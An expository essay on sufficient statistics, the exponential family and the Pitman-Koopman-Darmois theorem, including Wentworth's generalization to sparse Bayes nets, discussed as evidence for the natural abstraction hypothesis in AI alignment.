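# How often compact summary variables exist, and what that means for natural abstractions

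## What a compact summary is, and why the natural abstraction hypothesis needs one

A compact summary is a small set of numbers that keeps all the information in a large body of data about some question. Statisticians have studied such summaries since the 1920s, when Ronald Fisher first defined them precisely. More recently, some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have become interested in them because of the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is the conjecture that the world is full of compact summaries and that many kinds of mind learn the same ones.

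The simplest case is a coin flipped 1,000 times to find out how biased it is, with every result written down in order. If the flips don't influence one another and the coin stays the same throughout, the number of heads is the only thing in the record that bears on the bias. Once we know that 612 flips came up heads, we learn nothing more about the bias from knowing whether the 37th was a head.

### Sufficient statistics

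Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, described the purpose of statistical methods as "the reduction of data", by which a few quantities should stand in for a mass of observations too big for anyone to take in. The paper's terms *parameter* and *statistic* are still standard. A parameter is a number that fixes the model behind the data; for the coin, it is the probability of heads, θ. A statistic is any quantity computed from the data, such as the number of heads. Fisher thought that statisticians had badly confused themselves by using the same name, such as "mean", for both the true value and its estimate.

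The coin flips are also *independent and identically distributed*, meaning that no flip affects another and θ is the same for all of them. A particular record x with t heads therefore has probability θ^t (1−θ)^(1000−t), whatever order the heads came in. So given t, every arrangement of the heads is equally likely, whatever θ is. This makes t a *sufficient statistic* under the modern definition: given its value, the distribution of the full data doesn't depend on the parameter.

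Someone who lost the record but remembered the count t could place t heads at random among 1,000 positions, and this fake record would be as good as the real one for learning about θ. *Sufficiency* (Kempthorne, 2016) gives the general theorem. For any decision procedure that uses the full data, another procedure uses only the sufficient statistic, perhaps with some added randomness, and has the same expected loss at every value of θ.

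In practice people rarely check the definition directly. They use the *factorization criterion*: a statistic T is sufficient exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors,

P(x | θ) = u(T(x), θ) · v(x),

where u involves the data only through T, and v does not involve θ at all. To see why such a split is enough, fix a value t of the statistic and divide the probability of one data set by the total probability of all data sets with that value. The factor u(t, θ) sits in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and θ goes with it. For the coin, u is θ^t (1−θ)^(1000−t) and v is just 1.

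A sufficient statistic need not be small. The full record of flips, for example, is trivially sufficient. *Sufficiency and Estimation* (Dudley, 2003) gives a less trivial example. If one assumes nothing about the distribution behind a set of independent measurements, the sorted list of them is sufficient, but it is as long as the data.

What one wants is the sufficient statistic that discards the most. A *minimal sufficient statistic* is one that can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. The head count qualifies, and Kempthorne's proof is short. Let S be any other sufficient statistic for n flips. By the factorization criterion, θ^t (1−θ)^(n−t) = u(S, θ) · v(x). Write this out for θ = 2/3 and again for θ = 1/3, and divide one equation by the other. The v's cancel, the left side collapses to 2^(2t−n), and so

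t = ½ · (n + log₂[u(S, 2/3) / u(S, 1/3)]).

The right side depends on the data only through S, so anyone who has S can work out the number of heads.

Bayes' rule also gives a general way to construct a minimal sufficient statistic. Updating a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible values of θ, on the data gives the posterior distribution. As long as the prior doesn't rule out any value of θ, the posterior, seen as a function of the data, contains all the information the data have about θ and can be computed from any sufficient statistic, which makes it minimal sufficient. The alignment researcher John Wentworth relies on this fact in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*. For the coin with a uniform prior, the posterior is proportional to θ^t (1−θ)^(1000−t), so the single number t determines it.

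A best summary nearly always exists in principle, but it may not be compact. A posterior is a whole curve, and for many models no short list of numbers is enough to specify it.

A summary is also sufficient only relative to a model and a question. A run of 500 heads followed by 500 tails has the same number of heads as a well-mixed record, but it is strong evidence that the coin changed halfway through. Kempthorne points out that the data a sufficient statistic leaves out are irrelevant to the parameter only while the model holds, and that they are what one needs to check the model. The question can vary too. Shalizi (2025), in *Sufficient Statistics*, distinguishes parametric sufficiency, which is about an unknown parameter, from predictive sufficiency, where the summary must let one forecast future observations as well as the entire past would.

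### The exponential family

One number is enough for the coin because of the algebraic form of its probabilities. Write x = 1 for heads and x = 0 for tails. A single flip has probability θ^x (1−θ)^(1−x), which is the same thing as

(1−θ) · exp( x · log(θ/(1−θ)) ).

The data and the parameter meet in only one place, the product in the exponent. Models with this property make up the *exponential family*, whose general form is

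P(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(f(θ)·g(x)) / Z(θ).

Here g(x) is a fixed list of features of a data point, f(θ) is an equally long list of weights, h(x) is a factor that doesn't depend on θ, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the coin, g(x) is x itself, f(θ) is log(θ/(1−θ)), h(x) is 1, and Z(θ) is 1/(1−θ).

Multiplying the probabilities of independent draws adds their exponents, so the sum of g(x) over all the draws is a sufficient statistic. It has as many entries for ten million draws as for ten. *Exponential families* (Dudley, 2013) gives the normal distribution as an example with two features, x and x². The sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares (or, equivalently, the sample mean and variance) contain all the information the draws carry about its two parameters. The Pitman-Koopman-Darmois theorem gives the converse for independent draws from a smooth model with fixed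 support (the set of possible values does not depend on θ). Only exponential families have an exact summary whose dimension stays fixed as the number of draws grows.

### Latents, entropy and mutual information

A Bayesian treats θ as a random variable, which makes it a *latent*, an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observed data. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the bias of a die as the standard case. The rolls resemble one another only because they come from the same die, so they are independent once its bias is fixed.

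The *entropy* of a variable measures uncertainty about its value. It is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of the possible values, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify the value. The *mutual information* between two variables is how much learning one reduces the entropy of the other, on average, and it is zero when they are independent.

These quantities can differ widely, as they do in the coin example. With a uniform prior on θ, every head count from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, so the count has an entropy of log₂ 1001, or about 10 bits. The full record of flips has about 726 bits, of which 716 describe only their order. The mutual information between the record and the bias is only about 4.4 bits. The head count has the same mutual information with the bias, because a sufficient summary has as much mutual information with θ as the full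 data does. The rest of the count's 10 bits comes from chance in the flips.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The question "Does this system have a compact summary?" can mean several things, and the answer may be yes for one meaning and no for another.

*A summary's size can be measured in coordinates or in bits.* The number of heads is a single number however many flips there are, but the space needed to write it down grows slowly, from about 10 bits for 1,000 flips to 20 for a million. The classical theory counts coordinates, which can be misleading, as an example from Dudley shows. Interleaving the decimal digits of two numbers between 0 and 1 turns 0.27 and 0.94 into 0.2974, which holds both. Repeating this can pack an entire data set into one number without reducing it in any meaningful sense. Theorems about dimension exclude this trick by requiring the summary to be continuous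 or differentiable. Interleaving is neither, since two inputs as close as 0.0999 and 0.1000 can give results that are far apart. When a reader raised the same puzzle under Wentworth's post on the theorem, Wentworth answered that the result depends on a smoothness assumption. Counting bits avoids the trick because interleaving saves none, but a real number can have infinitely many digits, so one first has to choose a precision.

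A summary can be exact or approximate. Dropping any part of the head count loses some information about the coin's bias θ, but the loss may be tiny. Rounding the count to the nearest ten saves a little over 3 of its 10 bits and, by a rough calculation, loses less than a tenth of a bit about θ. This hardly matters for a coin, whose exact summary is already short, but it matters a great deal for a model whose only exact summary is as long as the data, because there may still be a short summary that loses almost nothing. Any claim that a summary loses almost nothing needs a stated measure of loss, and a natural one is the mutual information with θ that the summary fails to keep.

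*Can two observers each compute it?* A short, exact summary can still be specific to one person's data. Wentworth and Lorell work through a case with two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin, again with a uniform prior on the bias. Suppose a different observer sees each batch. Their head counts, which are sufficient summaries, match only about 3 times in 100, and knowing one leaves about 6 bits of uncertainty about the other. If each observer instead records only whether heads or tails had the majority (Wentworth and Lorell put this as the median of the flips), they agree about 98 times in 100. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, nearly all of it from coins within about 0.03 of fair. Wentworth and Lorell use the term *natural latent* for a latent that each part of the data reveals by itself and that also explains all the dependence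 between the parts.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, set out the hypothesis as a claim about physical systems and the minds that think about them. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, restate it in two parts:

1. Small high-level summaries of low-level systems exist.
2. Many different cognitive systems learn to use these same summaries.

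The summaries in the first claim are similar to sufficient statistics, except that they carry information about a distant part of the world rather than about a parameter. Let X be the detailed state of some system and Y something far away from it. A function of X is a sufficient summary for predicting Y if knowing the function's value gives as good a forecast of Y as knowing all of X. Wentworth claims that most physical systems have such a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. A gear, for example, consists of an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is all one needs to predict the rest of the gearbox. Another of Wentworth's examples is a sled on a slope. Billions of variables could conceivably affect its speed, from the weather to the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them will get the same speed every time.

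The second claim depends on what counts as the "same" summary. If one person records the number of heads and another the number of tails, they have encoded the same summary differently, which the claim allows. But it has to exclude an endless range of slightly different concepts. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine one mind that tracks a gear's rotational velocity and its temperature, and another that tracks only a weighted sum of the two, where the weights could vary smoothly. On their reading of Wentworth, minds do not spread out over such a range, and the concepts they use form a roughly discrete set. Not every mind needs to have every concept. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but will pick it up from a few examples.

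In Wentworth's version of the hypothesis, these summaries are also the concepts of ordinary human thought and language. People care about trees, cars and other people rather than the positions of particles, so an AI system needs some counterpart to those concepts to act on human values. If the hypothesis is true, many kinds of AI system will develop roughly the right concepts by learning about the world. Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and other researchers dispute parts of it.

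In the Topos Institute slides *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth argues informally that small summaries cannot be very rare, because science would not work as it does unless something like them turned up fairly often. But "fairly often" is vague, and the first claim of the hypothesis is about most physical systems, so a few well-behaved examples like the coin cannot settle it. The Pitman-Koopman-Darmois theorem restricts exact summaries of fixed dimension to exponential families, at least for independent draws. The claim therefore depends heavily on how many real systems fall in or near such a family, or have small summaries of a kind that the theorem does not cover.

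## Independent draws from one distribution

Darmois, Koopman and Pitman proved their theorem for independent draws from a single distribution. In this setting it is easy to see how much the choice of model matters. Suppose three instruments each produce a long stream of independent readings, and we want to keep as little of each stream as possible without losing information about the unknown parameters.

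One instrument's readings follow a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. At any sample size, the two running totals Σx and Σx² contain all the information the readings provide about μ and σ.

Another instrument's readings follow a Cauchy distribution with unknown centre θ. Its density, 1/(π(1+(x−θ)²)), is a bell-shaped curve like the normal one. But the tails fall off so slowly that the distribution has no mean, and the average of a million readings is no better a guide to θ than a single reading. The likelihood, which is the probability of the data seen as a function of the parameter, is proportional to 1 divided by

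(1+(x₁−θ)²) · (1+(x₂−θ)²) · … · (1+(xₙ−θ)²).

This product is a polynomial in θ of degree 2n with leading coefficient 1, and its zeros are the measurements plus or minus the imaginary unit i. The likelihood therefore determines every measurement, though not their order. The minimal sufficient statistic is the sorted sample, which is as long as the data.

The last instrument's readings are uniformly distributed between 0 and an unknown upper limit θ. Each has density 1/θ, so n independent readings have joint density θ^(−n) if the largest is below θ, and zero otherwise. The largest reading is therefore sufficient for θ.

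The samples {1, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 7} both add up to 12, and their squares both add up to 62, so they are identical evidence about a normal distribution. For a Cauchy distribution, {1, 5, 6} suggests a centre near 5.3 and {2, 3, 7} one near 2.7. For the uniform distribution, only the largest value matters, which is 6 in the first sample and 7 in the second. Two observers who model the same data differently may therefore need to keep quite different information.

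### The theorem

The Pitman-Koopman-Darmois theorem explains why the normal and Cauchy streams differ so sharply. In the version that Dudley proves, n independent draws come from some member of a family of distributions, and three conditions hold:

1. The possible values are the same for every member of the family and form a region without gaps, on which every density is positive and continuous.
2. The densities have continuous, bounded first derivatives in x. If x is a single number, a finite number of kinks does no harm.
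3. For some k smaller than n, there is a sufficient statistic that consists of k numbers and varies continuously with the data.

The family is then exponential, with at most k features. If k is 1, the theorem holds even without the condition on derivatives.

The third condition has to hold at only one sample size. If a continuous function reduces 1,000 draws from a smooth model to 999 numbers without losing any information about θ, then the model is exponential with at most 999 features, and the sums of those features are also an exact summary of a billion draws. The size of an exact summary therefore can't grow slowly with the number of draws n, for example as the square root of n. A smooth model of a single measured quantity either has an exact summary of fixed dimension or has no exact summary with fewer numbers than the data.

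The features are also essentially unique. Dudley shows that the model alone determines the smallest number of features and the set of functions one can build from them by scaling, adding and shifting. One statistician might describe the normal model with x and x², and another with x + 3 and (x − 1)², but each can convert the other's totals if they know the number of draws. People who share a model and a data set therefore agree on what to keep. If they see different draws from the same source, they add up the same features but get somewhat different totals, as with the two batches of coin flips.

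### From Fisher to the modern version

Fisher came close to the theorem well before anyone stated it. *Sufficient Statistics* traces the idea of sufficiency to a 1920 paper in which Fisher compared two measures of error in astronomical observations. In 1934 he asked what form a density must have if one number is sufficient for one parameter, and arrived at the exponential form. Führer (2019), in *Exponentielle Familien, Suffizienz und das Theorem von Darmois-Koopman-Pitman*, reads the original papers closely and finds that Fisher gave this form no special importance and went on to other questions.

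Three people then published the theorem independently. Georges Darmois presented it without proof to the French Academy of Sciences on 8 April 1935, in a report of less than two pages, and included it in a book the next year, again without proof. Bernard Koopman had submitted a paper to the American Mathematical Society about three weeks before Darmois's presentation. *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic* (Koopman, 1936) gave a careful proof, but only for analytic densities (those that equal their own power series near every point), and it spelled out the argument for just two parameters and three draws. E. J. G. Pitman's paper came out in December 1936. Its reasoning was looser, and later writers criticized the gaps, but Pitman also considered distributions whose range depends on the parameter.

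Much of the later work weakened the theorem's assumptions. *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971) points out that Pitman and Koopman had both assumed densities that are differentiable in the data and in the parameter. Barankin and Maitra generalized the theorem in 1963. The version above makes no assumption about how the densities vary with the parameter. Dudley credits the case where draws are single numbers to Lawrence Brown (1964), with earlier work by Evgenii Dynkin (1951), and the case where draws are vectors to Ole Barndorff-Nielsen and K. Pedersen (1968). This version is hard to find in the standard books. According to Dudley, Barndorff-Nielsen's 1978 monograph cites the result without stating it precisely, and Brown's 1986 monograph cites neither paper.

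Hipp (1974), in *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families*, required the summary, rather than the densities, to be smooth. Suppose each draw can take any real value, and a single number is sufficient for a sample of two or more draws. If that number is a locally Lipschitz function of the sample, the model must be an exponential family. Locally Lipschitz means that, within any small region, the summary changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the data. J. L. Denny also studied what different smoothness conditions allow, and Erling Andersen treated discrete data in 1970.

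### Why the theorem holds

Fix some reference value θ₀ of the parameter and define

φ_θ(x) = log [ p(x | θ) / p(x | θ₀) ].

This is the evidence that a single draw x gives for θ over θ₀. The probabilities of independent draws multiply, so their logarithms add, and the evidence from the whole sample is φ_θ(x₁) + … + φ_θ(xₙ). By the factorization criterion, a statistic T is sufficient exactly when one can compute this sum from T for every θ.

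Now consider all the functions f for which one can compute f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ) from T. Scaling such a function, or adding two of them, gives another. If T consists of k numbers, then at most k of these functions can be independent of one another and of the constants. That is the core of the theorem, and once we have it the rest is short. Call the independent functions g₁, …, g_k. Every φ_θ must be a combination of them,

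φ_θ(x) = a₀(θ) + a₁(θ)·g₁(x) + … + a_k(θ)·g_k(x).

Taking the exponential of both sides and multiplying by p(x | θ₀) gives the exponential family, with p(x | θ₀) as h(x).

To see why there cannot be more than k, suppose there were k+1 independent functions f₁, …, f_{k+1}. We vary k+1 of the draws and hold any others fixed. The Jacobian matrix of the k+1 sums then has f_i′(x_j) in row i and column j, which is the rate at which the i-th sum changes with the j-th draw.

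For at least one sample, this matrix has a nonzero determinant. Dudley proves it by induction on the number of functions. If the determinant were zero for every sample, expanding it along the last column would give

0 = c₁·f₁′(x) + … + c_{k+1}·f_{k+1}′(x),

where x is the last draw and the coefficients depend only on the other draws. The last coefficient is the same kind of determinant with one function fewer, so by the induction hypothesis we can choose the other draws to make it nonzero. Integrating over x then gives a linear relation between the functions and a constant, which contradicts their independence.

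Near a sample with a nonzero determinant, no two samples give the same k+1 sums. T determines the sums, so T must take a different value at each of those samples. No continuous map from k+1 dimensions into k can do this. For example, a continuous map from a patch of a plane into a line must send some different points to the same place. If the maps are differentiable, the chain rule is enough, because a map that passes through k coordinates has a Jacobian of rank at most k.

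The normal model with both parameters unknown has the features x and x². For two draws the determinant is 2(x₂ − x₁), which is nonzero whenever the draws differ, so no single continuous number can summarize the pair. The Cauchy model, with θ₀ = 0, has

φ_θ(x) = log(1 + x²) − log(1 + (x−θ)²).

The derivative of the last term becomes infinite at the complex points θ + i and θ − i. Each value of θ has its own pair of points, so no φ_θ can be a combination of the others. There are therefore as many independent functions as we like, so no fixed k is large enough.

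Pitman had a quicker derivation for the case where T is a single number. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ must be some function H(T, θ), and fixing θ at any one value shows that we can take T to be a sum Σg(x). If we change one draw x_r, this derivative changes at a rate that depends only on x_r and θ. That rate is also the slope of H in T multiplied by g′(x_r), so the slope can depend on the data only through x_r. The same argument applies to every other draw, so the slope cannot depend on the data at all. H is therefore a straight line in T, and integrating it over θ gives the exponential form.

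All of this requires independent draws, because it relies on the logarithm turning a product into a sum. The forum post *KPD is a weak obstruction* argues on these grounds that the theorem is less of an obstacle to minds with limited memory than it seems. If the order of the data doesn't matter, any summary can be written in terms of the power sums Σx, Σx², Σx³ and so on, and the post proposes keeping only the first few. But for n draws, the first n power sums contain exactly the same information as the sorted sample, so dropping the higher ones is a substantial assumption about the model. With independent draws and a smooth model, that assumption holds exactly only in an exponential family, so the proposal gains something only when the draws depend on one another.

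### What each condition does

*Smoothness.* This condition rules out packing tricks such as interleaving digits, but continuity alone is not enough. In 1964 Denny constructed, for any m, a continuous function that turns m real numbers into one and gives different samples different values, except on a set of samples that has probability zero under any model with a density. The usual definition of sufficiency ignores such exceptions, so Denny's function is a continuous one-number summary for every such model. Dudley excludes it by requiring the factorization to hold at every sample, and Hipp by limiting how fast the summary can change.

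Dudley illustrates the condition that the region has no gaps with a model that violates it. Each draw falls either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. One parameter sets the share of draws in the upper interval, and another tilts the density within both intervals. The model has two features, but for two draws the sum x₁ + x₂ is sufficient, because the gap makes it possible to tell from the sum how many draws were in the upper interval. A sum below 2 means both draws were in the lower interval, a sum between 2 and 4 means one was in each, and a sum above 4 means both were in the upper interval. With more intervals, spaced further apart, the sum can be sufficient for any chosen number of features and draws.

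*The range of possible values must not depend on θ.* The uniform model violates this condition, not smoothness, since its summary, the largest reading, is a continuous function of the data. An exponential is never zero, so all members of an exponential family have the same possible values. For the uniform distribution, the possible values change with θ, so log [ p(x | θ) / p(x | θ₀) ] is infinite or undefined for some x, and the proof fails at its first step.

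Führer goes through several cases of this kind that Pitman worked out. If only the lower limit of the range depends on θ, the smallest reading can be sufficient. If both limits depend on θ, the smallest and largest readings together can be. A density with an exponential form and a moving lower limit may need the smallest reading and a sum Σg(x). Pitman also found that in such cases the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data can fix a parameter, can grow faster than the number of draws. For the uniform model, Pitman's formula gives n²/θ², whereas with a fixed range the information normally grows in proportion to n. With 1,000 readings, the largest falls short of θ by about 0.1 percent on average, while doubling the mean gives an estimate that is typically off by nearly 2 percent.

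This exception is narrow. A moving limit can add the smallest or largest reading to the summary, but it doesn't remove the theorem's restriction on the shape of the density in between. The theorem still applies on any interval of values that are possible for every θ in some range. For example, we still need the whole sample for a Cauchy distribution with an unknown centre, even if we also cut it off at an unknown upper limit.

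*Continuous data.* If each draw has only m possible outcomes, the number of times each one occurred is a sufficient summary. This summary needs only m−1 numbers, because the last count follows from the number of draws. For a die, five counts are enough, whatever the model and however many rolls. Every model that gives each outcome a positive probability fits inside an exponential family whose features are indicators of the individual outcomes, so the theorem rules out very little when the number of possible outcomes is finite.

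Strictly speaking, this applies to any instrument that records a fixed number of digits. A sensor with 16-bit output has 65,536 possible readings, so its data can be summarized by 65,535 counts. That is far smaller than a data set of a billion readings, but larger than one of a thousand. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10^236 possible values. A varied collection is unlikely to contain the same image twice, so the counts would just list the images in it. The theorem matters in practice when the number of possible outcomes is far larger than the sample.

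The packing trick also becomes possible again when the data are discrete. Each count lies between 0 and n, so all of them can be written as the digits of a single integer in base n+1. Requiring continuity doesn't prevent this, because every function on a discrete set is continuous. Discrete versions of the theorem therefore need either different conditions or a measure of size in bits.

When each draw is a list of r numbers, the theorem compares the length of the summary with n, not nr. Suppose each draw contains 100 measurements, and only the first, which follows a Cauchy distribution, has anything to do with θ. The n relevant measurements are then a sufficient summary a hundred times smaller than the data, even though the model is not exponential. Much of the compression that interests Wentworth is of this kind. The experimenter with the sled, for example, discards billions of irrelevant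 variables. The theorem doesn't limit how much irrelevant data one can discard, only how far one can combine the relevant parts of many draws.

### How restrictive the theorem is

The exponential family includes many of the models that statisticians use most, such as the normal, binomial, Poisson, gamma and beta distributions. It leaves out many others that are just as ordinary, such as the logistic distribution with an unknown centre and Student's t, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. The Cauchy distribution has the heaviest tails of the standard cases of Student's t.

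Mixtures are probably the most important omission. Suppose each draw comes from one of two fully known normal distributions, centred on 0 and 3, and the probability w that it comes from the second is unknown. If each draw were labelled with its source, the number of draws from the second distribution would be sufficient for w. Without labels, each draw contributes log(1 − w + w·r(x)) to the log-likelihood, where r(x) is the ratio of the second density to the first at x. Different values of w give linearly independent functions of x, so no compact summary exists. Hidden categories like this are common, for example when someone measures a group of animals without knowing the species of each.

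A distribution can also be very close to the family and still have no compact exact summary. A t distribution with 1,000 degrees of freedom is so close to a normal one that, by a rough calculation, it would take millions of draws to tell them apart. Yet its exact summary is the full sorted sample, while the normal model needs only two totals. Many real quantities are roughly normal because they are sums of many small effects, but being roughly normal doesn't guarantee a compact exact summary.

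*KPD is a weak obstruction* points out that almost every parametric model one can name has a useful sufficient statistic. This fairly describes textbooks, but it is weak evidence about the world, because for most of the history of statistics people calculated by hand and had good reason to prefer models in which a few totals were enough to summarize the data.

The post makes a better case for the exponential family with the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose we know only the average values of certain features of a quantity. Of all the distributions that match these averages, the one with the greatest entropy assumes the least beyond them, and it belongs to the exponential family with exactly those features. A reader commenting on the blog post *Sufficient statistic paradox* concludes that the statistic comes first and the distribution follows from it, so it is unsurprising that they fit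 together. This seems right as an account of how a person might choose a model, but it doesn't make the choice a good one. Someone who records only the mean and variance of Cauchy data will get a normal model from this procedure and will have thrown away most of the data's information about the centre.

*Sufficient statistic paradox* is mainly about a 1988 essay by the statistician Persi Diaconis. Diaconis wrote that statistics is useful only if it reduces large amounts of data to a few numbers that people can interpret. The theorem suggests that this is impossible "unless nature follows highly specialized laws which no one really believes". Diaconis proposed avoiding the paradox by letting the summary grow with the data or by using one that is approximately sufficient.

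Allowing the summary to grow doesn't help with independent draws of a single smooth quantity, because if an exact summary has fewer than n numbers for even one sample size n, the model must be an exponential family. It can help with discrete data. For words drawn from an unlimited vocabulary, the list of distinct words and their counts keeps growing, but usually much more slowly than the sample. Allowing the summary to be approximate looks more important than allowing it to grow, and with large samples it works even for the Cauchy distribution.

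One can also keep the model and change the definition of sufficiency. People often estimate parameters by maximizing a function other than the ordinary likelihood. For such methods, Gayen and Kumar (2022), in *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions*, call a statistic sufficient if any two samples with the same value of the statistic have objective functions that differ only by an amount independent of θ. When the objective function is the ordinary log-likelihood, this is the usual definition.

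One of their alternatives, due to Jones and colleagues, averages a power of the density over the sample where the ordinary method adds up logarithms. Up to a term that doesn't involve the data, it is

(1/(α−1)) · log [ (1/n) · Σ p(x | θ)^(α−1) ],

with α a fixed number other than 1. For a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the density is proportional to (1 + (x−μ)²/3σ²)^(−2). Setting α to 1/2 raises it to the power −1/2, which leaves the quadratic 1 + (x−μ)²/3σ². The average of a quadratic depends on the data only through Σx and Σx². So the same two totals that are sufficient for the normal model are sufficient here, for a model that needs the whole sample under the ordinary likelihood. The same holds, with a suitable α, for any known number of degrees of freedom above 2.

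Gayen and Kumar then prove a counterpart of the whole theorem. For a common range and differentiable statistics, a summary of fixed dimension exists under this likelihood only for power-law models, which have the form

p(x | θ) = Z(θ) · [ h(x) + w(θ)·f(x) ]^(1/(α−1)).

As in the exponential family, the data and the parameter interact only through a fixed list of features f(x), but a power replaces the exponential. Changing the likelihood can also make a sufficient summary insufficient. For binomial data, the total number of successes is sufficient under the ordinary likelihood, but Gayen and Kumar show that it is not sufficient with α = 2.

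The original theorem still holds for the t distribution despite their result. The two totals determine this method's estimate but not the posterior, so a Bayesian who kept only the totals would lose information. With three degrees of freedom, the method's estimate of μ is the sample mean, whose variance in large samples is twice that of the best estimate from the full data. Someone who keeps only the two totals therefore needs about twice as many draws to locate μ equally well.

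## Many variables linked in a sparse network

Suppose engineers place 10,000 temperature sensors along a river and read them all at the same moment. Let x_i be how far the water at sensor i is above or below its usual temperature. A fraction θ of this difference survives the trip to the next sensor, and sun and wind add some random heating or cooling on the way, so

x_i = θ·x_{i−1} + noise.

The engineers want to know θ. The original PKD theorem doesn't apply, because it requires independent draws, and they have a single snapshot in which each reading depends on the one upstream.

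The snapshot may still have a compact summary. If the noise is normal with variance 1, the part of the log-likelihood that involves θ is

θ·Σ x_i·x_{i−1} − ½θ²·Σ x_{i−1}²,

and these two sums contain all the information the readings provide about θ. If the noise follows a Cauchy distribution, the likelihood is proportional to 1 divided by the product of all the terms 1 + (x_i − θ·x_{i−1})². As with independent Cauchy readings, this product is a polynomial in θ, and its zeros determine every pair of neighbouring readings up to sign. The engineers would have to keep essentially the whole snapshot.

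Wentworth's generalized PKD explains this contrast. It covers large systems in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others, as in most physical systems. In a river, for example, a change upstream reaches the mouth only through the water in between.

### Exception variables

In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth begins with a case that has no links at all. The variables are independent given θ, but each can have its own distribution, as when many laboratories measure the same physical constant with different experiments. Suppose D numbers are enough to summarize everything the n results reveal about θ. The probability of the results must then have the form

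P(x | θ) = (1/Z(θ)) · exp( f(θ) · Σ_{i∉E} g_i(x_i) ) · ∏_{i∉E} P(x_i | θ₀) · ∏_{i∈E} P(x_i | θ).

Here θ₀ is an arbitrary reference value of the parameter, f and the g_i have at most D entries each, and E is a set of at most D *exception variables*. The variables outside E provide information about θ only through a sum of features, as in an exponential family, while those in E can depend on θ in any way.

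Exceptions are possible because a summary of D numbers can include a few raw results. Suppose 999 laboratories have normal errors of known size and one has Cauchy errors. A weighted sum of the 999 normal results, together with the raw Cauchy result, is a sufficient summary with D = 2. If D is as large as n, every variable can be an exception, so the theorem doesn't restrict any of them.

When n is much larger than D, the vast majority of variables must follow the exponential form, but the few exceptions can hold most of the information. If the 999 normal errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the Cauchy instrument has a scale of 0.001, the Cauchy instrument provides about 99.8 percent of the Fisher information about θ.

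If a summary of D numbers exists, the distribution has the form above, with up to D exceptions and up to D features. Conversely, any distribution of that form can be summarized by storing the exceptions and adding up the features of everything else, but this may take 2D numbers. With D = 2, for example, the form allows two Cauchy instruments and two features, which together need four numbers. Wentworth points out that for independent variables one can prove a sharper version, with at most D exceptions and features in total, so that D numbers are enough. The difference hardly matters when n is far larger than D.

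### The version for networks

The main theorem is about a *Bayes net*, a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable's distribution depends directly only on its *parents*, the variables with arrows pointing into it, so the probability of the whole system is a product of local factors:

P(x | θ) = ∏ P(x_i | parents of x_i, θ).

In the river, each sensor's only parent is the sensor just upstream. If a D-number summary exists, the probability must again have the exponential form, apart from some exceptions. The only change is that each feature g_i can depend on a variable and its parents together. The product x_i·x_{i−1} in the river's summary is one such feature.

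Exceptions now come in clusters, each containing a variable, its *Markov blanket*, and the children of everything in the blanket. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once we know their values, the rest of the network provides no further information about the variable. If no blanket has more than k variables, Wentworth puts the number of exceptions at less than k²D. For the river, k is 2 and each cluster has up to four members, so a long chain actually reaches 4D.

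Wentworth's example of a sparse network is a circuit of NAND gates, simple logic gates that can be combined to build any digital computer. Each gate has two inputs and feeds two other gates, each of which also takes input from one more gate, so k is 6 and there are fewer than 36D exceptions. Counting the cluster directly gives at most 15D. In a circuit of a million gates with a ten-number summary, even the looser bound leaves more than 999,600 gates that must follow the exponential form. The circuit only illustrates how sparse a complicated system can be, because the theorem is about continuous variables and a gate's output is 0 or 1.

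The theorem is useful only when the network is sparse. If one variable interacts directly with most of the others, a single cluster can include nearly the whole system.

### How the proof works

Suppose G(x) is a sufficient summary of D numbers. The posterior is minimal sufficient, so it is a function of G(x). We can treat the posterior as a very long list with one entry for each value of θ.

Wentworth divides every entry by the one at θ₀ and takes logarithms. By Bayes' rule, each entry is now the same log-likelihood ratio as in the proof of the original theorem, plus a term from the prior that we can subtract because it doesn't depend on the data. In a network, this ratio is a sum of local terms, and we have

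F(G(x)) = Σ φ_i(x_i, parents of x_i),

where φ_i is the list of values of log [ P(x_i | parents, θ) / P(x_i | parents, θ₀) ], one for each θ. Wentworth calls this an *additive summary equation*. On the left, everything passes through D numbers. On the right is a sum of many terms, each of which involves only a few variables.

Now change one reading x_j slightly and record how fast each entry of the list changes. Doing this for every reading gives n columns of rates. Any change in the list has to pass through the D numbers in G, so by the chain rule at most D of the columns can be linearly independent. For the river with normal noise and θ₀ = 0, the column for a sensor in the middle is

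θ·(x_{j−1} + x_{j+1}) − θ²·x_j.

Every column is a combination of θ and θ², so at most two columns are independent. With Cauchy noise, the number of independent columns has no such limit.

The rest of the proof relies on sparsity. We choose a state of the system where the number of independent columns is at its maximum, and a set B of at most D variables whose columns span all the others. A variable's column depends only on that variable and its Markov blanket, so if we hold the variables in B and their blankets fixed, the columns for B stay the same however we change everything else. The other columns must stay within the span of B's columns, because a column outside it would raise the number of independent columns above its maximum.

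Integrating the rates of change then shows that any local term that doesn't involve a frozen variable has the form

φ_i = U(θ)·g_i(x_i, parents of x_i) + constant,

with the same U, of at most D entries, for all such terms. Taking exponentials gives the exponential form. The argument leaves the terms that do involve a frozen variable unrestricted, and these are the exceptions.

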